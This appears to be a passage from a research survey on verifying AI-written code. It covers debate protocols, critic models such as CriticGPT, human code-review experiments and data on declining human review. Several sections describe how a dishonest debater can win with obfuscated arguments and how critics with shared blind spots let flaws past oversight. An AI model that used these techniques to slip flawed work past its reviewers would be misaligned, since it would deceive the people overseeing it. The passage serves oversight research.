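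The prover may need an impossible amount of time to do this. For more modest computations, later researchers designed "doubly-efficient" proofs, in which the prover does a polynomial amount of work and the verifier does much less. All these methods require a mathematically precise description of the task, and nobody has one for a person's opinion of whether code does what they wanted. Theorists therefore model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that Shamir's theorem does not hold for computations that consult an oracle.

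Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain why. If a result depends on all of a thousand judgements being right, the verifier has to check all thousand. They show that a single prover is enough if the result is robust, meaning it would stay the same even if a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the judgements were wrong. The verifier can then spot-check, and in their protocol that needs the fewest judgements for this case, the number grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. They consider robustness a natural assumption, since people make mistakes and one can ask several people and take the majority answer. The assumption seems a poor fit for certifying code, though, because a single bad line can change the right verdict on the whole program, even if asking several people protects against misjudging that line.

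### Adding an opponent

Debate deals with the black box by adding a second prover. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent said the most useful true things, and that agent wins while the other loses.

To see what this could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with any fast algorithm $H$. With a single agent offering evidence, $H$ can settle problems in NP. With two agents and one statement each, it can settle questions of the form

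$$\exists x \; \forall y \; H(q, x, y),$$

where $q$ is the question, $x$ is Alice's statement and $y$ is Bob's reply. The programmer's task has this form. Alice offers a program, Bob offers an input on which he says it fails, and the judge runs it. If Bob plays perfectly and still can't win, the program is correct on every input. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE.

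Longer debates can settle disputes about computations too long for the judge to repeat. Suppose Alice claims to know the result of a program that runs for a billion steps. She states what the computer's memory contains at the end and at the halfway point. Bob picks the half that he says contains an error, Alice states the memory contents at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat this process. After about 30 rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. The method works only if the program is deterministic, so that both debaters are talking about the same run.

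Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge has to read. They describe a computation as a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's address, its claimed value and the values of its two inputs. This comes to $\log_2 s + 3$ bits for a circuit of $s$ gates, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

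The debaters do the rest of the work, and both results allow them unlimited computing power. Bob can find the wrong gate in an ordinary computation by running it himself, so the judge saves effort because Bob has repeated Alice's work. Irving and colleagues' argument also depends on the claim that in debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they regard whether this holds in any given setting as an empirical question. Chen and colleagues doubt that real debaters would have equal abilities, or that one of them would be truthful.

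In the 2023 protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of work to win, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is, so a person might rule on only a few sentences of a long contract. But the debaters must be able to write out their whole argument in steps that a person could check. For software, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that writing out the whole argument can be infeasible because the version that people can judge may be far longer than the one that an AI can judge.

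### When nobody can find the flaw

One way to check a long argument is to break it into parts and explore only the disputed ones. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debates of this kind with human debaters and judges, often on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", where both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither knows which step is wrong.

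They use RSA-2048 to illustrate the problem. This 617-digit number is known not to be prime, but nobody has published its factors. The dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could reliably tell which one, round after round, could factor the number.

In the physics debates, the dishonest side could pick a subclaim that would support its answer and had about an even chance of being true even if the answer was wrong. It could then argue for that subclaim and repeat the process until it was either defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything. If an argument has a thousand steps and one is wrong, checking twenty at random finds the error only 2% of the time.

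The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones are long too. Barnes and Christiano laid out less than half of one honest argument, and that part alone had about thirty steps. Whether a long argument is honest or not, one debater says that an error is unlikely, the other says that there must be one somewhere, and almost every step the judge looks at is fine. Barnes and Christiano conclude that not finding a flaw justifies trust only if the argument is small enough for a random search to find one, or robust enough to survive a few. The exception is when the judge has good reason to think that the opponent would have found any flaw.

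Obfuscation matters less in code when a critic can show that the program fails. A critic who knows one failing input can get the program rejected without locating the faulty line. Obfuscation is still a problem when the critic suspects a hole in a security system but can't produce an attack.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a game between a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob. Alice splits her claim into subclaims. Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true, but doesn't have to find the flaw in her argument. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. A human judges only the last subclaim. If Alice named the direction correctly, her reward is proportional to Bob's error.

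Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's error is only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error falls to about 0.01. So Alice gains little from hiding a flaw she can't find herself.

In general, they prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average winnings low with effort comparable to hers, provided the number of subclaims per round, $q$, is treated as a small constant. Their bound on Bob's effort grows as $2^{3q}$, a factor of 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

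The protocol must also let an honest Alice win, which requires her argument to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ of changing. One example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. This is stable with $\rho = 4$, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be overturned to change the verdict. Without stability, Bob can defeat a correct argument by expressing a little doubt about many of its parts, so the protocol can reject good work, although it still protects against bad work.

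Stability is hard to get for code. If a program works only when all ten of its modules work, the definition gives $\rho = 10$, the number of subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues promise savings over writing out the whole argument only when $\rho$ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. In their software example, Alice supplies many tests that together make it likely that the code works, though no single test is convincing. This argument is stable, but its conclusion is weaker than the claim that the code has no serious defect.

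An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, which is about catching flaws in long arguments. The error came from the way the preprint defined stability. The original team missed it in their proof, and three researchers who are now coauthors found and fixed it.

### What a critic's silence tells you

Under the 2023 protocols, the user of a trained model trusts its output unless a second model points out a flaw. No human takes part in the check. How much the user should trust output that passes depends on the share of flaws the second model catches and on how much of the work was flawed to begin with.

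Suppose that 300 of 1000 programs are flawed, and that a critic with no false alarms catches 80% of the flawed ones. It reports 240 programs and passes the other 760, of which 60, or about 8%, are flawed. If it catches only 40%, it passes 880 programs, of which 180, or about 20%, are flawed, which isn't much better than the original 30%.

If $f$ is the share of flawed programs and $R$ is the critic's recall, the share of flawed programs among those it passes is

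$$\frac{f(1-R)}{f(1-R) + (1-f)}.$$

The share of programs that are flawed to begin with matters as much as the critic. If 90% are flawed, as might happen with large and difficult changes, about 64% of the programs that the critic with 80% recall passes are still flawed. Recall also varies with the kind of flaw. It is close to zero for obfuscated arguments, even for a critic that does well elsewhere, so average recall can be misleading about the work that matters most.

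Adding critics helps less when they miss the same flaws. If three critics each catch 80% of flawed programs and their misses are independent, only 0.8% of flawed programs get past all three. But critics trained on similar data may miss the same flaws. Suppose 10% of flawed programs have a kind of flaw that no critic can detect, and each critic catches eight ninths of the rest. At least 10% then get past all three. Each critic still catches 80% overall, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

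| Critics that pass a program | Flawed, if misses are independent | Flawed, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| Any number | approaches 0% | never below 4.1% |

Of the flawed programs, the second critic checks only those that the first one missed. Half of these have the invisible flaw, so the second critic catches 44% of the missed programs rather than 80%. To find out how much an extra critic helps, you have to measure its recall on the flawed programs that the others missed. A different kind of check, such as running the program, may help more than adding a third critic.

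### Which assumptions hold for code

Code satisfies some of these assumptions unusually well. If the debaters disagree about what a function returns on a certain input, the judge can run the function. In an example from the prover-estimator paper, a reviewing model disputes one step of a large pull request (a proposed change to a code base). The argument narrows to a library's behaviour and then to which version of the library is in use. A person can look that up without understanding the change. Running a program also produces a record of its steps automatically, so nobody has to write out the argument for a single run.

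This works best for one run of a deterministic program. Programs that depend on timing, network traffic or other users may behave differently when the judge repeats the run. A claim about all inputs has no execution record, so it needs a general argument, such as a machine-checked proof.

Unstated intent is a harder problem. In the file-access example, whether an administrator's link out of `/safedir` should work depends on what the client wanted. The theorems assume an oracle whose answers, or at least their probabilities, are fixed in advance, but a client who never thought about links has no such answer to give. Irving and colleagues similarly note that you can't usefully debate a hidden fact, such as whether a coin landed heads, if nobody ever shows the coin. A critic can still help by asking the client about links, but the client then has to make a decision that the specification left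 open.

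## How well people find defects in code they did not write

In ordinary code review, a programmer reads a colleague's change and either approves it or asks for revisions. The change comes with no proof that it is correct, and no opposing debater points out the weak step, so reviewers have to find any flaws themselves.

Experiments can measure a reviewer's recall, the share of defects they find, because researchers know which defects the code contains. Records from working projects cover far more code but usually can't be used to measure recall, because they include only the defects that somebody noticed.

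### Reading code against running it

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) compared reading a program with two ways of testing it. The participants were 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation and 42 advanced students. The four small programs contained 34 faults. Most were mistakes the original programmers had made, and the researchers added others typical of real software. Each participant worked on three programs, using a different technique on each.

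Code readers got the specification and the source code, but couldn't run the program. They worked out what each small piece of code computed, combined these findings into a description of the whole program, and compared it with the specification. Functional testers chose inputs based on the specification and ran the program on them. Structural testers chose inputs that would make every statement run at least once, and only then saw the specification and checked the output against it.

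Among the professionals, those who read the code found 1.24 more faults per program than the average of the two testing groups (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.75), and about 1.5 more faults per hour. This surprised the professionals, who had thought functional testing was the most effective technique. Reading did less well among the students. In one group, it tied with functional testing, and both beat structural testing. In the other, the three techniques performed about equally.

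Testers can miss a fault because none of their inputs triggers it, or because they don't recognise the wrong output. Basili and Selby recorded every input, so they could tell these cases apart. The testers reported only 70% of the faults that their own runs had made visible. Checking code by running it still takes judgement, because someone has to know what the output should have been.

The professionals also estimated what share of the faults they had found. Readers' estimates correlated strongly with the actual share (0.79), but functional testers' estimates had no detectable correlation with it. A reviewer who can't tell how much they have missed has no good basis for certifying that no serious faults remain.

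The programs were small, and the participants had just been trained in this way of reading. Two earlier experiments used other ways of reading. Reading did worse than testing in one, and in the other it found as many faults but took more effort. The advantage may therefore come from the demanding method of reconstructing what the program does, rather than from reading itself.

### Reviewers find what they are looking for

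Reviewers also have to think of the right kind of problem. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software practitioners, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The request didn't mention security. Each participant saw one of two versions of the code, both of which failed to check user input.

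One version inserted an employee's ID directly into a database query, so an attacker could enter text that the database would treat as part of the command. This is called SQL injection and is a textbook vulnerability. The other version accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what or where it was, and invited anyone who had missed it to look again.

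| | SQL injection (80 reviewers) | Missing range check (66 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Both versions contain the same basic mistake and can be fixed with the same kind of check, but reviewers were three times as likely to find the better-known version. The warning helped, but 60 of the 146 participants still did not find the vulnerability. Braz and colleagues had also planted an ordinary bug, and some reviewers who did not notice the missing range check said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability.

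If reviewers miss flaws independently, a group of three has a better than 90% chance of finding the familiar flaw, the SQL injection, but it takes ten reviewers to reach 90% for the unfamiliar one, the missing range check. A group with shared blind spots would need more reviewers.

People are much more likely to find vulnerabilities when they are asked beforehand to focus on security. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants a code change with two vulnerabilities: an error message that revealed sensitive information and the use of a weak encryption algorithm. Those asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect vulnerabilities as those given no special instructions. Giving other groups a security checklist as well made no significant further difference, even when the checklist was short and tailored to the vulnerabilities in the code.

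Many of the reviewers who missed a flaw evidently knew enough to find it but were looking for something else. This is encouraging for oversight, because telling reviewers what to look for takes almost no effort. But it only helps with kinds of problems that somebody has thought of in advance.

Reviewers miss vulnerabilities even when they know to look for them. When researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, none found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Braz and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that manual review can be impractically expensive, because finding a vulnerability may take several reviewers.

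Participants in these experiments had never seen the code before and had no responsibility for it, which probably lowered their detection rates. But they were also volunteers or paid reviewers with only one task, while a working programmer may have ten other changes waiting. The exact percentages therefore don't transfer to other teams. The experiments also used human-written code, so they don't show whether people find mistakes made by AI more or less often than mistakes made by people, especially if training has selected for mistakes that reviewers miss.

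### Rebuilding the author's idea of the program

One of the programs that Basili and Selby used shows why reading code is hard. A student wrote it for a programming course, to manage lists of up to five numbers. A variable called `LSTEND` keeps track of where the list ends. In outline, two of the program's functions do this:

```
NEWLST:  return 0            (start an empty list)
LSTLEN:  return LSTEND - 1   (report the length)
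```

Each line looks reasonable alone. But `NEWLST` treats `LSTEND` as the number of items in the list, which is 0 for an empty list, while `LSTLEN` treats it as the next free position, which would be 1. Either convention would work if the program used it everywhere, but mixing them gives an empty list a length of −1.

To find this fault by reading, you have to work out what `LSTEND` is supposed to mean, and no comment in the program explains it. Someone writing a new version can pick a convention, but a reviewer has to infer the author's convention from inconsistent code. Once a critic has put the two lines side by side, a reader can confirm the fault by subtracting 1 from 0.

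Readers can find other faults with less reconstruction. The same program's function for reversing a list copies the last item over the first without saving the first, so 1, 2, 3 becomes 3, 2, 3. A reader can see this from the function alone, without knowing anything about `NEWLST`.

Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied code review at Microsoft in 2013 and found that the main difficulty was understanding the change. How much work this takes depends on the size of the code, how much of the relevant context the reviewer can see, and how well the reviewer knows the program.

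Larger programs are harder to check because their parts depend on one another. The list program has nine operations. If a comment defined `LSTEND`, a reviewer could check each operation against the definition, for a total of nine checks. Without the comment, the reviewer may have to compare the operations with one another, and there are 36 pairs. Good documentation works a little like a certificate, although the reviewer still has to check that the code matches it.

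Context matters because review tools usually show only the changed lines and a few lines around them. If a colleague edits `LSTLEN`, the reviewer may not see `NEWLST` unless they look for it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that the load on reviewers and the number of defects they find depend on the size of the change, how widely its edits are spread and how the tool presents it.

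A colleague who has worked on the list program for a year already knows what `LSTEND` means and may notice the problem immediately. Braz and colleagues wrote new code for their experiment so that no participant would have this advantage. General experience seems to help less than knowing the code. Among Basili and Selby's participants, years of professional experience correlated at 0.22 with the number of faults found and at 0.41 with faults found per hour. In the 2021 experiment, people who reviewed code often, or who thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code, were more likely to find the planted vulnerability.

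If agents write most of a code base, fewer reviewers will know the surrounding code from having written it. Reviews may then take longer or find fewer defects, even if the code is no worse than before.

None of these experiments measures the generation–verification gap, because the reviewers didn't also have to write the code. They show that reviewers miss many defects, but not that the same reviewers would have written better code. Some evidence suggests that people who write code overlook similar problems. Braz and colleagues describe research in which 40 computer science students wrote code to store passwords. Half of them got a task description that didn't mention security, and none of those stored the passwords securely. The researchers asked the other half for a secure solution, and twelve of them achieved some level of security. If writers and reviewers both forget about security unless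 someone reminds them, having a second person review the code adds less than it appears to.

### What project records count

Code review records don't show how many defects the reviewers missed. If reviewers at a company report ten defects in a month, the code they reviewed may have contained eleven or two hundred.

Braz and colleagues cite a finding that only about 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, concern potential security flaws. Chromium's programmers may rarely write such flaws, or its reviewers may rarely notice them, and you can't tell which from the comments alone. Researchers can learn more by starting with vulnerabilities that were discovered later and examining the reviews that missed them, but this still leaves out vulnerabilities nobody has found yet.

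Counting defects also misses other benefits of review, such as spreading knowledge of the code around a team and helping new members learn how things work. A review that finds nothing may still have been useful, because one more person now understands the change. That understanding also makes the next review easier, so a team that stops reading its own code might not notice the harm for some time.

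### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests and a panel of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

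The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests.

| | Earlier level | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
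| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human-written review comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. When volume doubles and the number of commented reviews stays the same, it seems likely that people are reading less carefully. A silent approval doesn't prove this, since good code may need no comment.

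This did no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality, as He and colleagues point out, because more lenient review can also keep it high. Reverts are more informative because they happen after the code is in use.

For a revert to appear in the records, the merged code has to be defective, someone has to notice the problem and trace it to that change, and the team has to undo the change instead of patching it. If the probabilities of these steps are $d$, $n$ and $u$, and we ignore reverts made for other reasons, the revert rate is roughly

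$$r = d \times n \times u.$$

A team's revert rate can stay the same while more defects reach users. Suppose 10% of merged changes have a serious defect, someone traces 30% of those defects to the changes that caused them, and the team reverts a third of those changes. The revert rate is then 1%. If weaker review raises the defective share to 15%, but busier people trace only 20% of the defects, the revert rate is still 1% despite the 50% increase in defects.

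A flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden increase in obvious breakage, which people would notice and undo quickly. It is much weaker evidence about security holes that nobody has attacked, or about code that works today but will be hard to change next year. He et al. similarly conclude that their results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out quality costs.

The number of reverted changes can also grow while the share of changes that are reverted falls. The researchers estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, revert pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8. People who depend on the software are affected by the number of failures rather than the share of changes that fail.

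Teams often repair a bad change instead of reverting it, so the researchers also looked at bug fixes. Fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. The data couldn't show whether these fixes repaired new AI-written code or old bugs that the team finally had time for. In the week or two after an AI-authored change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

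Even if quality did stay the same, it would be hard to say what that implies about human reviewers, because the company had no comparison group in which human review stayed at its old level. Automated review grew as human review shrank, and may have caught defects that people no longer caught. The models that wrote the code may have improved. Human reviewers may also never have caught many of the defects that lead to reverts, in which case reviewing less would make little difference to the revert rate.

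### Whether people are reviewing less elsewhere

This was one company that had no limits on spending for AI tools and a public target to meet. Results from public code are more mixed.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, a share that stayed roughly constant from early 2024. The median gap in review rate between these and pull requests with traceable AI use was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. The clearest decline was among contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Their review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to 40% when counting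 only repositories that were active throughout.

Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend in public pull requests written by agents. In mid-2025, more than half of those that merged had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' pull requests therefore appear to get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work.

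Developers who oversee coding agents have to find defects in code they did not write. The developer who wrote the request knows what they wanted, which helps them check the result. But they may have overlooked the same case when writing the request that the agent overlooked when writing the code.

Researchers also disagree about how much discussion agents' work gets. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it examined merged faster on average than human-written ones, but those from four of the five received more comments. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' pull requests, in total and per line changed. Automated comments may explain part of the disagreement, because software now writes many of the comments on pull requests, and these can look like human scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that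 most pull requests written by people and AI together were closed without explicit review. It also found that those from people with little ownership of the code base went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

Merge speed also doesn't establish whether code is easy to review. A change may merge quickly because it is simple, because the author explained it well or because nobody read it. People may give agents the easier tasks, which would make agents' work look easy to review even if it isn't.

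Programmers' accounts help explain what might be happening, but they can't establish how often it happens. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and used language models to analyse a sample of 3,100 about code review. Some programmers complain that agents produce code faster than anyone can review it, and some fear that teams will stop understanding their own software. Others think that AI can take over the reviewing. The researchers warn that vocal early adopters and companies selling AI tools are overrepresented, and that AI may have written some of the posts. They propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the effect of AI on software depends mainly on the team's expertise and how it organises review.

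## How well model critics find defects in code

An AI reviewer can read each change in full for a few cents, however many are waiting. But it can miss defects and report ones that don't exist, so a person has to work out which reports are real.

### Summaries before code

The experiment that raised Leike's confidence in AI-assisted evaluation was about summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to criticise the summaries. People found more flaws when they saw the critiques, but some of the extra flaws might not have been real, so the researchers also asked people to write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The people who wrote the flawed summaries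 judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted reviewers, so the critiques don't seem to have made reviewers much more likely to accept invalid criticisms.

Saunders and colleagues also measured the generation–verification gap. They compared a model's generation, discrimination (telling whether an answer is flawed) and critique (saying what the flaw is) by the quality of the answers each produced. For generation, this was the average quality of a single answer. For discrimination, the model wrote two answers and kept the one it rated less likely to be flawed. For critique, the model wrote two answers and criticised both, and the researchers kept the one whose critique a person considered less serious.

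Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. If it writes two independent answers to each question and picks one at random, it will be right 60% of the time. A perfect judge would be right whenever at least one of the two answers was correct, which is 84% of the time. The closer the model gets to 84% when it chooses between its own answers, the better it is at judging its own work.

Choosing among answers by discrimination or critique worked better than taking a single answer, except on tasks the model couldn't do at all. Critique worked better than discrimination on addition and a reading test. Discrimination worked better on summaries and a logic puzzle, which suggests that the models could sometimes detect a bad answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it. For summaries, the gap between discrimination and critique was about the same in larger and smaller models.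 This gap matters for critique-based oversight because a person can't confirm a flaw that the critic doesn't describe.

These results show that a model can often pick the better of two of its own answers, but not that it can certify a single answer as correct. Summaries have no objective standard of correctness, so the researchers had to rely on people's opinions. They also listed as a limitation of their approach that evaluation is not always easier than generation. For example, evaluating a plan to solve climate change may raise economic questions that are as hard as the original problem.

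### A critic trained on planted bugs

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. They wanted to train it on people's ratings of critiques, but raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. So they first asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.

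The same contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew about at least one real bug, they could easily tell whether a critique had caught it. The researchers used reward modelling to train the critic on these ratings. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

Contractors who reviewed the code without a model's help could run it and consult manuals, and they spent fifty minutes on each review. They still caught substantially fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT. They also caught fewer than ChatGPT did when simply asked for a critique, which is more surprising because the contractors who planted the bugs had tried to choose ones that models would miss. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' results mainly to their making fewer comments, and then to gaps in their domain knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. They think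 some people could surely outperform the models.

The second test used natural errors, which were bugs in ChatGPT's code that a person had already noticed. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of comparisons, compared with more than 80% for planted bugs. This test probably favours people, since it includes only bugs that somebody had found. Preferences also don't measure recall, because raters considered accuracy and conciseness too.

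The models reported nonexistent bugs and trivial issues much more often than people did. In the file-access example, CriticGPT also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, although the request never mentioned writing. At least one of its comments on an encryption function described a bug that wasn't there.

Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though more than those of unaided contractors. They often deleted comments but less often added any. The model therefore seems to have found most of the bugs, while the contractors improved precision by removing bad comments. This is roughly the division of labour that Leike had in mind.

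McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Most of it wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

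The two figures aren't directly comparable because the 24% covers only answers the critic objected to, which were probably worse than average, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. If the critic had objected to a quarter of the answers and 24% of those objections had held up, it would have exposed problems in 6% of all the answers. Reading a critique may also have swayed some reviewers against the answer. About three quarters of the objections did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

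### Longer and harder code

The answers in CriticGPT's training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens, and the critic saw no other files. McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs spread across many lines, of which the `LSTEND` fault in the student's list program is a small example. Planted bugs are probably more local than natural ones, since a contractor makes one by editing an existing answer. A natural error can also be a wrong overall design or something the author forgot to write.

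In one harder test, critiques from CriticGPT's predecessor, an early GPT-4-sized critic, did not significantly help contractors identify correct solutions to difficult programming contest problems. The researchers had ChatGPT attempt each problem repeatedly until they had one solution that passed the contest's tests and one that failed. Contractors then had twenty minutes to pick the correct one without running any code.

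McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because they used far more computation to find the solutions than to criticise them. They sampled one critique per solution and didn't study the effect of sampling many more. If they are right, a critic needs more computation to check the results of a longer search, so a small, fixed amount for review won't be enough as generators improve.

The code experiments also complicate the earlier finding that models can recognise flaws they can't describe. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to predict only whether code contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Asking a model to name a specific flaw can therefore reveal bugs that a yes-or-no question misses.

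### Precision against recall

A critic that lists more possible problems will usually catch more real ones, but it will also raise more false alarms. CriticGPT makes this trade-off explicit. It generates 28 candidate critiques and chooses the one with the highest value of

$$\text{predicted rating} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}.$$

Raising $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which are more comprehensive but also contain more invented bugs. The researchers didn't know which setting would be best for training other models.

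Trębacz and colleagues prioritized precision in the code reviewer that OpenAI released to its customers in 2025, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. *CR-Bench (2026)*, a benchmark of AI code reviewers, reports that engineers complain that noisy comments make them less productive.

Trębacz and colleagues' formula for the benefit of showing a finding implies that the right balance depends on how hard findings are to confirm. Suppose a reviewer has ten possible findings. Four are 90% likely to be correct, three are 50% likely and three are 20% likely, so on average 5.7 are correct. As before, assume a correct finding saves 10 and a false alarm does damage of 1.

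| Cost of verifying a finding | Minimum probability worth showing | Findings shown | Real defects shown, on average | Real defects withheld, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 10 | 5.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 55% | 4 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

When suspected defects take a lot of work to verify, it makes sense for a critic to leave more than a third of the real ones unreported. Such a critic is pleasant to use, but when it reports no defects, that is weaker evidence that the code is sound.

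When training a code generator, Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from automated checks than they would from a deployed reviewer, because the checks take up no developer's time. In exchange, the checks catch more mistakes. They also get extra information about the task, which a deployed reviewer would have to guess. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the training checks and the deployed reviewer as separate systems, and results for one may not hold for the other.

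### A reviewer in daily use

CriticGPT received only a question and an answer, whereas OpenAI's later reviewer can open any file in the repository and run code. Trębacz and colleagues compared GPT-5 with and without these abilities. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had them, and further training for code review improved it again. Giving a critic more information can improve both precision and recall, while changing its instructions mostly trades precision for recall.

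By October 2025, the system was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of those that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote entirely by itself. Of these comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests.

Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on model-written code. The figures are consistent with that, but they measure what developers did, not whether the comments were right. A developer may make an unnecessary change to satisfy the reviewer, or ignore a real defect because it isn't worth fixing. People may also pay less attention to comments on code they didn't write, which would lower the 46% even if the comments were just as accurate. The figures also don't show whether there were defects in the 64% of Codex's pull requests that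 received no comment.

OpenAI is also reporting on its own product. It mentions fewer follow-up bug fixes after merging and more than 80% positive reactions to comments, but outsiders can't check either claim against the data. In the talk about the system, OpenAI's Trębacz warned that people had already begun to rely on it for verification, which could remove the human scepticism that a code base still needs.

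### What a test on known issues can measure

Trębacz and colleagues measured how much effort checking takes. They collected comments that an earlier reviewing model had made on OpenAI's code and that people had confirmed, then counted how many of the same issues the newer reviewer found under different limits on its thinking. It found a large share of the serious issues with a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used. Larger budgets mostly reduced false alarms.

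This is some of the most direct evidence that finding flaws can take less effort than writing code. But the test set contains only defects that an earlier model found, so a similar model can probably find them too. Suppose a code base has 100 serious defects, and the earlier model found 40 of them. If the newer model finds 36 of those 40 and 9 of the other 60, its recall is 90% on the test set but only 45% on the code base. Running the test more carefully wouldn't reveal the difference, because nobody has a list of the other 60. If the newer model reports a defect that isn't in the test set, someone has to investigate to tell whether it is real.

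Recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code as the budget shrank. The bias in the test set doesn't obviously explain this, since the human-written code was also tested only on known issues. The mistakes left in model-written code may take more thought to spot. If so, checking saves the least effort on the code that critique-based oversight is meant to cover.

### Independent tests

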